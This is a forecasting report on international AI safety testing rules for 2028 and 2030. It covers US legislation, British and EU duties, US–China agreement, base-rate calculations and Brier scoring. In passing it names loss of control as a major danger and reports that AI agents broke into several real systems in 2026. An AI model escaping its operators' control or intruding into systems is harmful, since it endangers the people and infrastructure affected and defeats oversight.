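The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that the major powers already worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. Neither the U.S. nor China gains if a model helps a terrorist with a pathogen, whoever built the model. The article draws on a Strategic Foresight Group report that proposes rules limited to these dangers, covering models that were trained with at least 10^26 to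 10^27 FLOP and far exceed earlier models' abilities. The article also favors testing before release and a reporting deadline of about 72 hours.

The best part of the argument is that governments began with narrow, practical measures in civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, and wider systems grew from them. Agreeing on a short list of dangers would also require little trust, because each country could run its own tests without sharing the secret ones.

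The article overstates the evidence from China. It cites a framework by Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia, which calls for testing for extreme risks before release, and documents from the standards committee TC260, but all of these are voluntary. The tests that Chinese regulators expect before a public launch mainly check what a chatbot says. The article also shouldn't list manipulation as an undisputed danger, since no American state law on frontier models covers it. The June executive order, which the article offers as a template, asks developers for up to 30 days of early access and focuses on cybersecurity, the subject on which the American and Chinese governments are least likely to share information.

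The main argument for expecting rival countries' tests to stay different is that sharing them could reveal sensitive information. A good hacking test shows how well a country's models can attack, and perhaps which weaknesses its testers know about. A good test for biological weapons contains some of the knowledge it is meant to protect. The US government has classified its process for measuring cyber abilities, and it is very unlikely to give a rival what it hasn't yet shown to most of its allies.

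The United States and China also treat AI as a contest for influence over other countries. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who convened the San Francisco meeting, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that the United States must make American-led systems "the global default". After the signing, the Chinese foreign ministry criticized closed, exclusive circles, according to 金融界. Science and Technology Daily accused the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026). A country that wants others to buy its models has a motive to promote its own tests too.

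The two arguments are compatible because they concern different levels of convergence. The shared interest is enough to support a common list of dangers and a way to warn each other about incidents. Neither requires the two sides to see each other's tests, which their rivalry gives them a reason to refuse. Regulators in banking and medicines went further and agreed on methods that both countries use, but they were measuring capital and clinical trials, which reveal no weapons. Loss of control may be the most promising subject for a joint method, because a test of whether a model obeys its operators reveals less than a test of how well it hacks.

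### Britain's plan for a convention

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and plans to use it to pursue an AI safety convention. Unlike any group in the membership table, the G20 includes both the United States and China, along with the EU, Russia, India and Brazil. Of its 19 member countries, only Britain, Canada, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration, while at least four others (China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia) belong to the Shanghai organization.

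The plan fits Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds's case against acting alone, because a convention that included the United States would remove much of the risk of losing access to American models. That same risk makes Britain unlikely to push for a text that Washington opposes, and the Trump administration has ruled out mandatory licensing at home.

The timetable is tight as well. The Council of Europe took about two years to negotiate its convention, even though the governments mostly agreed, and ratification took more time. The G20 works by consensus and has no permanent secretariat to draft a treaty. Its earlier promise on clearing derivatives took effect only through national laws, which the EU and the United States then took three years to reconcile.

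Britain will therefore probably have to choose between two kinds of agreement. An agreement that China, Russia and the United States could all sign would have to be short, perhaps listing dangers and requiring governments to warn each other, while leaving each country free to test as it likes. An agreement that made testing compulsory could start with the Paris signatories and the EU, but would leave out the countries where companies build most frontier models. Importing countries could still enforce it on models sold in their markets, and the EU's size would make enforcement a more credible threat than a British law alone.

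## Probabilities for 2028 and 2030

By the end of 2030, there is about an even chance that a US federal law will require tests of frontier models before release. The chance is about one in nine that any authority will formally accept another country's test of such a model by then. The most likely outcome, at 42 percent, is a patchwork of national rules with no common duties or clear blocs. These probabilities, and all those below without a named source, are this report's own judgements as of early December 2026.

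### Seven questions

Each question has two deadlines, December 31, 2028 and December 31, 2030. An event in 2027 or 2028 counts for both.

1. US testing law. Congress enacts a statute that obliges developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, or to let someone else test them, before public release. Executive orders, voluntary accords and state laws don't count.
2. British testing duty. British legislation obliges developers of general-purpose models to test them or submit them for testing. If it only gives officials a power to demand tests, that counts once they have used it on a developer.
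3. Common method. Binding rules in at least three of the ten members of the AI institute network name the same published method for testing frontier models. France counts separately from the EU only if it has a rule of its own.
4. Accepted test. An authority states in writing that it will rely on another country's test of a frontier model instead of running its own. One-way acceptance counts. Reading a foreign result as background does not.
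5. Shared incident fields. The EU, China and the US federal government all oblige AI developers to report serious incidents, and all three ask for the date, what happened, how severe it was and what the developer did about it.
6. EU retreat. The EU repeals its duty to test models that pose systemic risk, or suspends it for at least a year. Raising the compute threshold doesn't count, because a fixed threshold covers more models every year.
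7. US–China text. Both governments sign the same written text, binding or not, that commits each of them to test frontier models for at least one named danger.

| Question | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| US testing law | 30% | 50% |
| British testing duty | 15% | 35% |
| Common method | 4% | 14% |
| Accepted test | 4% | 11% |
| Shared incident fields | 8% | 19% |
| EU retreat | 8% | 15% |
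| US–China text | 12% | 22% |

The question on a US law is whether Congress has enacted one, not whether it is in force. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the president signed it in September 2027, it would count as enacted by the 2028 deadline, though most of its duties would not begin until March 2029.

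Listing what will not count also helps. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, a question about 2025, excluded executive orders, general technology laws, research funding and provisions that only define AI. The crowd's final forecast was 1 percent, and Congress passed no such law.

### One forecast, step by step

The question about an accepted test best illustrates the method because the precedents in product safety, finance and data protection are all relevant to it. The AI institutes formed their network in November 2024, about six years before the end of 2030, so the comparable figure from each field is the number of attempts that reached recognition within six years.

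Dividing successes by attempts is unreliable with so few attempts. If none of ten had succeeded, the estimate would be zero, although an eleventh could succeed. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction, adds one success and one failure, so the estimate for s successes in n attempts is (s+1)/(n+2).

| Field | Recognition within six years | Corrected rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product safety | 1 of 10 | 2/12 = 17% | 0.5 |
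| Finance | 3 of 8 | 4/10 = 40% | 0.3 |
| Data protection | 3 of 7 | 4/9 = 44% | 0.2 |

The weights reflect how closely each field resembles AI testing. Product safety gets 0.5 because its authorities had to trust a foreign laboratory or inspector, as AI institutes would. Finance gets 0.3 because its regulators also supervise a few large companies that change quickly. Data protection gets only 0.2 because the EU was judging other countries' laws rather than test results. The weighted average is 0.5 × 17 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 44, or 29 percent.

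The next step is to adjust this figure for what is known about AI. This is easier with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 29 percent is odds of 0.41. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a number above 1 if it makes acceptance more likely and below 1 if it makes acceptance less likely.

| Evidence | Multiplier |
|---|---|
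| No two governments have opened formal talks on accepting AI test results, whereas the precedents all began with talks | 1/3 |
| Any authority in the world can make the answer yes, and one-way acceptance counts | 2 |
| Laboratories still get different scores for the same model | 0.5 |
| Washington keeps its cyber tests secret and wants to test American models first | 0.7 |
| The Paris signatories want comparable results, and Britain and Canada want to recognize each other's security practices | 1.3 |

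The multipliers come to 0.30 together, which lowers the odds from 0.41 to 0.125. Converting back, 0.125 / 1.125 is 11 percent.

The multipliers are guesses, though each has a reason. The 0.7 also reflects doubts about the American testing center. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. A foreign regulator could hardly defend relying on a test if voters thought politicians had influenced the result.

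*Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, already proposes that members of the network recognize one another's evaluations, but it warns that diplomatic tensions could end their cooperation. A proposal is much weaker evidence than talks, so it gets no multiplier.

The 2028 estimate uses the attempts that succeeded within four years, which were none of ten, two of eight and two of seven. The same weights give 20 percent. The multiplier for talks that haven't started falls from a third to a fifth, because this is a bigger obstacle when only two years remain, and the result is 4 percent.

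### How far the answer moves

| Change | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| All three fields weighted equally | 13% |
| Product safety only | 6% |
| Finance only | 17% |
| Data protection only | 20% |
| All 25 cases pooled | 11% |
| No success in product safety within six years | 9% |
| Two successes in product safety within six years | 13% |
| Multiplier for the absence of talks removed | 27% |
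| Multiplier for the absence of talks halved, to one-sixth | 6% |

The choice of field can roughly halve or double the estimate, and one disputed start date among the product cases changes it by two percentage points. The estimate depends most on what counts as talks. Someone who thinks the institutes' joint exercises already count should put the probability closer to 27 percent than to 11 percent.

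The small samples would justify a wide range even if everyone agreed on the multipliers. If every long-run rate was equally plausible beforehand, one success in ten is compatible with a true rate from 2 to 41 percent. The EU also took part in most of the 25 cases, so they provide less information than 25 independent cases would. A reasonable estimate is 11 percent, though anything from 5 to 30 percent is defensible.

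### The other six questions

Trade and banking precedents are weak evidence of whether Congress will pass a US testing law, so the reference class for that question is past Congresses. Neither the Congress elected in 2022 nor the present one has passed such a law. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, September 2026) described the chance to act before the midterms as essentially gone, and little time remains before the session ends in January. Counting both Congresses as failures, the rule of succession gives (0+1)/(2+2), or a 25 percent chance that the Congress sitting from January 2027 will pass one.

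The odds roughly double because three bills would let the government block dangerous models, one of them has sponsors from both parties, and Democrats will control Congress. But President Trump would have to sign the law, or Congress would have to override his veto. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that Trump considered mandatory review in May but chose a voluntary one in June, which gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. This cuts the odds by about a third, to 30 percent by the end of 2028.

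If the next Congress also fails, the same rule gives 20 percent for the one after it. That Congress will work with a new president, and a poll published by Hashim and colleagues found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. Raising the odds by 60 percent to reflect this gives 29 percent. The probability by the end of 2030 is therefore 30 + 0.7 × 29, or about 50 percent.

The best reason for a lower probability is that the voluntary approach may seem to be working. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed to appoint an outside auditor, form an internal safety team and publish a schedule for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due a month later. If the companies meet these dates, some members of Congress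 will see less need for a law. But the auditors have no deadline to finish, so a company could keep its promise for years without any audit results.

Preemption of state laws is the other complication. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft in September would have combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws. The three newer bills don't override stronger state laws. Either kind of bill would make the answer yes if it required tests before release, but a bill that only banned state laws would not.

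The British figures for 2028 are low because ministers have just rejected a testing duty and fear losing access to American models. The 2030 figures are higher because a general election is due by August 2029 and a US law would remove much of the objection. Britain could also count as a yes without a dedicated AI law if officials applied the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill's clause on foreign AI companies to a developer.

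The network must first publish a common method precise enough to cite, but its July 2026 guide leaves the settings to the evaluator. Three governments must then write the method into binding rules, but only two members, the EU and South Korea, currently have a national testing duty to attach it to. International standards take about three years to write, so everything would need to go well for both steps to be finished by 2028.

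The question on shared incident fields needs several things to happen at once, so the method is to multiply their chances. By the end of 2030:

- the US has a federal duty to report (50 percent, as for testing, since a federal law would probably cover both)
- China has a duty specific to AI developers (50 percent)
- the EU keeps its duty (95 percent)
- the three forms share the four fields, given that all three exist (80 percent)

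The product for 2030 is 19 percent. Multiplying treats the events as independent, but they probably aren't, because one bad accident could prompt both Washington and Beijing to act. The true figure may be a little higher. For 2028 the chances are 30, 35, 97 and 80 percent, and their product is 8 percent.

The US figure could also be too low because the administration's AI task force told companies in October to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. That instruction isn't legally binding, but officials who have already asked for reports have an obvious reason to want a legal requirement.

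The question compares forms rather than definitions because the definitions are unlikely to match. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that lawmakers wrote the Act's definition of a serious incident for finished AI systems and didn't adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. As a result, it is unclear even within the EU which events involving a model count as serious incidents.

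The EU is unlikely to retreat from its frontier AI duties, since its 2026 amendments postponed other parts of the AI Act but did not change those duties. There is still some chance that it will, because it did postpone rules that companies found expensive, and Washington has used tariffs to press it on other regulations. The leaders of the US and China have met repeatedly and announced a dialogue, but they have produced nothing in writing on testing. The G20 in 2027 is the most likely occasion for the two countries to sign a text.

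### Four outcomes

The seven questions can have any mixture of answers, so this section sorts the possible results into four outcomes, based on six governments: the EU, the US federal government, Britain, China, Japan and South Korea. A scorer goes down the list and stops at the first description that fits.

- Broad harmonization. The EU, the US and at least two of the other four require developers to test frontier models for help with weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and all of them use the same published method.
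- Common duties with separate tests. The same governments require such tests, but their methods differ.
- Two or more blocs. At least two groups, each with two or more governments, have adopted a common method of their own in official rules or guidance, and no government belongs to both groups. Governments outside the six count here.
- Patchwork. None of the above is true.

AI safety testing requirements now differ from country to country. The US has no federal duty to test, and the organization that China founded in Shanghai doesn't appear to have issued a testing method.

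| Outcome | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad harmonization | 1% | 4% |
| Common duties with separate tests | 11% | 24% |
| Two or more blocs | 20% | 30% |
| Patchwork | 68% | 42% |

There is about a 45 percent chance that both a US law and the EU's duty will exist in 2030. If they do, there is a 62 percent chance that at least two of the other four governments will have a similar duty. South Korea already has a testing duty, though its act does not name dangers such as weapons or loss of control. China has guidance on both dangers that it could make binding, and Britain would have lost its main objection. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 28 percent chance for the two best outcomes combined. Perhaps one in seven of those cases would include a shared method, so the chance of broad harmonization is 4 percent.

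The remaining 72 percent divides between blocs and a patchwork. A group around China has perhaps a 45 percent chance of adopting a common method by then, and a group of American allies and European states has a 75 percent chance. The chance of both is about 34 percent. Adding 8 percent for the possibility that the EU and the US lead separate groups gives blocs 42 percent of the 72, or about 30 percent overall.

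The probability that companies will test for the same dangers is the sum of the figures for harmonization and common duties. Only the harmonization figure is relevant to whether a single test could be valid everywhere, and even harmonization would not mean that governments accept each other's results.

### Three events that would change the figures

The next table gives the probabilities for the end of 2030 if one of three events happens. A grave incident here means one in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

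| | No assumption | Grave incident by the end of 2028 | US law by the end of 2028 | EU retreat by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | – | 10% | 30% | 15% |
| US testing law | 50% | 75% | 100% | 35% |
| British testing duty | 35% | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Accepted test | 11% | 18% | 19% | 8% |
| Broad harmonization | 4% | 9% | 10% | 0% |
| Common duties, separate tests | 24% | 41% | 48% | 3% |
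| Two or more blocs | 30% | 27% | 20% | 32% |
| Patchwork | 42% | 23% | 22% | 65% |

The definition of a grave incident comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) conducted between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance of such an event by 2050. If one occurs, the experts gave a one in four chance that it comes by 2031, which works out to about 16 percent overall. The estimate of 10 percent by the end of 2028 assumes a slightly faster pace because agents broke into several real systems in 2026.

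A serious incident would make laws more likely in almost every country, but the laws would not necessarily be similar, as countries' differing responses to the shocks of 2026 showed. In this forecast, such an incident therefore raises the probability of a US law by 25 percentage points but the probability of broad harmonization by only 5.

A US law would raise the probability of common duties slightly more than an accident would, because the outcome requires a pair of jurisdictions and the US is the missing one. An earlier law would raise it more, because other governments would have three years to follow if the next Congress passed it in 2027, but only months if it passed in 2030.

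An EU retreat would almost rule out common duties, since that outcome requires the EU to have a testing duty. The 3 percent covers a suspension that ends before 2030. Companies would still test, because American developers would have to obey state laws and China would still clear models before launch, but they would be under less pressure to test in the same way.

These probabilities must also be consistent with each other. If common duties have a 24 percent chance overall, a US law by 2028 has a 30 percent chance, and common duties have a 48 percent chance once that law passes, then their chance without the law must be about 14 percent, because 0.3 × 48 + 0.7 × 14 is about 24. A forecaster who put the chance without the law at 24 percent would have to raise the overall figure.

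### What others forecast

Most published forecasts concern American action, and their wording differs too much for the numbers to be compared directly. Metaculus, which combines volunteers' forecasts, has a question titled *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*. It stood at 21 percent in late July 2026, with 820 forecasters, and covers only events in 2026. Manifold's play-money market on the same question stood at 26 percent in May. Under the criteria quoted on Manifold, a requirement must bind private developers and apply because of a model's general capability, so the voluntary order in June doesn't seem to qualify.

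Metaculus also asked whether a federal law, regulation or executive order would mandate safety checks before January 20, 2029. The forecast was around 35 percent in August 2025 (Metaculus, *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29*, 2025) and 25 percent that October. The 30 percent given above for the end of 2028 is for a statute alone, which is harder to get than an executive order, but it is higher than the October figure because Anthropic's Mythos model, the new bills and the midterm results all came later.

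One prediction market shows how much these forecasts depend on the news. Octagon's *Will Trump order pre-release federal review of AI models?* (2026) tracks a contract on whether President Trump would order a review process before 2027. On May 5, after a report of a 16-page draft order, the price rose from 37 to 66 percent. It fell to 48 the next day, which Octagon attributes to news of voluntary testing agreements, and was 55 on May 9. The contract's summary doesn't say that the review must be mandatory, so the price may reflect expectations of either a voluntary or a mandatory order.

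Some prediction markets are too small to use. Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* gave a 69 percent chance of a law before 2029 but 66 percent before 2030, even though the later deadline includes the earlier one. Its probabilities for a law before 2031 and for no law by then added up to 105 percent instead of 100.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey asked about restrictions on particular models, not about laws. Its median expert and median superforecaster both gave a 50 percent chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts gave 25 percent by 2028 and 75 percent by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, but that didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

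That 50 percent equals the chance of a US testing law given above, but the two questions could easily have different answers. The EU already has powers it could use to block a release, and forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to them. Those who expected a late one thought companies would hold back dangerous models themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

In October 2025, 49 Metaculus forecasters gave a 60 percent chance that at least one frontier model would be released in 2029 without outside testing for dangerous capabilities (sandman, 2025, *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation*). This is compatible with a good chance of testing laws, because one untested model is enough for a yes and a law may let developers do the tests themselves. The forecast on another question on the page was a 10 percent chance of a formal US veto over frontier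 models before 2028.

In October 2024, Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* gave a 20 percent chance by 2030 and 30 percent by 2035. In June 2026, Metaculus gave a 5 percent chance that a treaty limiting artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, would be signed before 2030. Only 29 people had made a forecast on that question. The 22 percent above is for a text that need not be binding or limit anything, which is much easier to agree on.

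Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that more than 80 percent of the foreign-policy experts whom the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked about 2035 expect AI governance to be fragmented. "Fragmented" is vaguer than the categories used here. The forecast above gives blocs and a patchwork a combined 72 percent for 2030, or 96 percent if the term also covers common duties with separate tests. More than 70 percent of the experts named a serious accident as the most likely trigger for change, which fits the large effect of a grave incident in the scenarios.

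The experts split almost evenly on whether a few actors will still control frontier AI in 2035 (46 percent) or dozens of states and other groups will be able to build it (54 percent). Testing requirements are designed for a small number of developers. If the majority is right, many dangerous models could go untested even if the forecasts above come true.

CFR's questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order* asks whether, by 2035, a multilateral treaty will be in force that binds its signatories on frontier AI and has a verification mechanism "beyond voluntary reporting". The question is precise, but the answers run from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and nobody can score "unlikely" without knowing what probability the respondent had in mind.

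### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 30 percent forecast of a US law scores 0.09 if no law passes and 0.49 if one does. Lower is better, and someone who always gives 50 percent scores 0.25. With four possible outcomes, the score is the sum of the squared differences for all four. If 2030 ends in a patchwork, the forecast above scores 0.04² + 0.24² + 0.30² + 0.58², or 0.49, against 0.75 for someone who gave each outcome 25 percent.

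A score from seven questions shows very little about a forecaster's skill. If the probabilities for 2030 were exactly right, the average number of yes answers would be 1.7 and the average Brier score 0.16, but zero or four yes answers would also be unsurprising. The questions are also linked, because one US law could make the answer yes to several of them. A forecaster may therefore do well or badly mainly because of one vote in Congress.

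It is better to compare forecasters on the same questions than to judge one alone. A simple baseline is to assume that nothing will change and give every question a 2 percent chance of yes. This baseline will score better (lower) than the forecasts above if all seven answers are no, but it will score 0.96 on any question where the answer is yes. If the probabilities above are right, its expected score on the 2030 questions is about 0.23, compared with 0.16 for theirs.

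Forecasters should date each revision and keep the old figures, so that the score covers the whole period and not only the last guess before the deadline. They can also learn faster from questions that resolve sooner:

- All six companies in the White House accord publicly name an outside auditor by January 31, 2027: 40 percent.
- A committee of the House or Senate approves a bill that requires tests of frontier models before release, by December 31, 2027: 55 percent.
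- The European Commission fines the developer of a general-purpose model under the AI Act, or restricts such a model, by December 31, 2027: 12 percent.
- The Shanghai organization publishes a method for testing AI models by December 31, 2027: 20 percent.
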